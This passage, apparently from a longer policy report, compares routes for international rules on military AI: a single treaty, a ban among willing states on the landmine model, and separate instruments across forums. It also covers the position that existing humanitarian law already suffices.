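On 17 June 2026 UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in Geneva for research, dialogue and training. Over the next two days it held its second Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. UNIDIR says the conference began in March 2025 as a platform for dialogue. Neither the centre nor the conference can adopt rules, but both give engineers, companies and diplomats a regular place to meet. A working group would need that contact with technical experts, because few delegations have anyone who can judge a test protocol.

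### Who would do the work

Diplomats argue mostly about who adopts the rules. Someone also has to run them, and existing bodies could take on some of the tasks:

| Task | Who could do it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and circulate declarations | UNODA, which already runs the arms register | A mandate and an agreed form |
| Revise forms and test methods | A technical group supported by UNIDIR's centre | Authority to make changes without a new treaty negotiation |
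| Store fingerprints of software and logs | A neutral state or a UN office | Secure storage and rules on who may ask for a comparison |
| Pass on urgent incident notices | National duty officers, through direct channels | Agreed message formats and a duty to acknowledge |
| Inspect software and records | No existing body | Trained staff, rights of access and money |
| Decide whether a state broke the rules | A meeting of the parties or the International Court of Justice | Consent, and a voting rule that the accused can't block |

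States could start the first four tasks within a few years and at modest cost. Inspection would be a larger commitment. The OPCW employs roughly 500 people to check chemicals, which change far less often than software. The last row matters most for enforcement because B could veto a finding against itself if the parties judged breaches by consensus.

### One treaty

A single treaty on military AI could assign every duty by function and lifecycle stage and put one organisation in charge. It would use one definition, so B couldn't describe the example system as a weapon in one forum and as office software in another. It would also give inspectors a legal right of access, which no voluntary framework can provide. Negotiators could trade concessions across different parts of the treaty. For example, states that buy military AI might accept inspections in return for help with testing, and exporters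 might offer that help in return for rules that also bind their competitors.

Major powers could block a treaty in a forum that requires consensus, but states have got around such a block before. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus. Within a week, supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Russia stayed out. A majority can therefore adopt a treaty without a major power's consent, and that power may join later, but the majority can't force it to.

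Negotiators worked on the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade. A treaty on military AI that took as long would have to describe software that doesn't exist yet. Its drafters could put only the functions and basic duties in the treaty and leave test methods to a technical body, but cautious states would then have to accept rules before reading them.

### A treaty among willing states

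Supporters of a ban often cite the landmine ban as a precedent. In May 1996 CCW parties tightened their rules on mines but would not ban them. That October Canada invited governments to return in a little over a year and sign a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. More than 160 eventually joined, and they have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. Campaigners used the same method for cluster munitions a decade later.

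The best argument for a treaty among willing states is that they can write strong rules quickly, because opponents have no veto. The rules may also influence countries that stay out. The United States never joined the mine ban, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines and hardly used them for three decades. For military AI, members could also act together as buyers. If fifty armies refused software without agreed test records, a company in a non-member country would probably produce those records.

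The states pressing for a treaty may soon have reason to try. In October 2026 Belgium warned that a failure to adopt a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Public opinion could help, as it did with mines. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty, published a survey in which 94% of British respondents supported a treaty to control AI weapons. People may answer differently if they believe an enemy will keep such weapons.

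Russia, which never joined the ban on anti-personnel mines, has used them heavily in Ukraine. The United States sent such mines to Ukraine in 2024, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all moved to leave the treaty, citing the Russian threat. Armies expect far more from AI than they did from mines, so an AI treaty without the leading military powers would face pressure on members to leave from the start. Members allied with the United States would also have to decide whether their officers could act on targets that American software had ranked.

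This route therefore suits some functions better than others. Supporters of the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people could explain it in one sentence, as campaigners did with the landmine ban. Detailed duties for targeting software would be harder to campaign for and would constrain members every day.

### Separate instruments in separate forums

States could also divide the work among several bodies. The CCW would deal with autonomous weapons, and a General Assembly working group would handle declarations and incident reports for other military AI. Nuclear powers would make commitments about their own command systems. Exporters would set licensing rules through Wassenaar, engineers would write test standards, and the United States and China would run their own alert channel.

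The main argument for this arrangement is that much of it already exists. Progress in one forum doesn't have to wait for agreement in another, and a state can join only the parts it likes. The United States opposes a UN process but might exchange incident notices with China. China supports a working group but isn't a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. The instruments can also differ in form, so states could make a ban on certain weapons binding and keep the test methods voluntary and easy to revise.

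The drawback is that no one is responsible for the gaps. The example system could be too indirect for the CCW, too minor for a US-China channel and absent from the export lists. A powerful state can also take each proposal to whichever forum is least likely to act on it, as Russia arguably did when it suggested the Disarmament Commission. Small foreign ministries have to follow all the meetings or leave some to others.

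States could reduce these gaps by using the same terms, software version numbers and report forms in every forum. B would then fill in one record of an update and send the relevant parts to A's licensing office, the testers and the UN. Just Security argues for a universal process as a "center of gravity" for the scattered talks, with a working group that produces recommendations on specific topics. It suggests that a consensus rule might bring in Russia and the United States, since they could then block any outcome they opposed. That may be acceptable for voluntary forms and definitions, but for a ban or an inspection right it would probably lead to the same result as in November.

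This is the most likely route over the next few years because no major power has to change its position first. It also leaves the other two open. If the CCW group produces a good text in 2028 and one or two states block it, supporters could take the text to the General Assembly or open it for signature themselves.

### States that consider existing law sufficient

Russia holds that humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons. In a 2024 working paper cited at the review conference, it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defence interests. The United States also relies on existing law and would add only voluntary guidance.

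Good arguments support this position. The rules on distinguishing soldiers from civilians apply to any technology, and the basic ones already bind every state, including those that would never join a new treaty. A new treaty could also make matters worse. If it listed forbidden uses of AI, a state might claim that an unlisted use was permitted. Strict rules could also delay software that identifies ambulances better than tired analysts do.

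Most governments at the conference replied that the drafters of the laws of war did not have automated targeting decisions in mind, according to Jurist. The more practical problem is that existing law states the result an army must achieve but leaves out most of the steps. It requires feasible precautions but doesn't set the number of test clips, the form of a decision log or the deadline for telling a neighbour about a faulty update. B could accept that the law is complete and still gain from agreeing these details with other states. Russia and the United States could agree them too without conceding that the law has gaps, if the agreement were voluntary and dealt with procedures.
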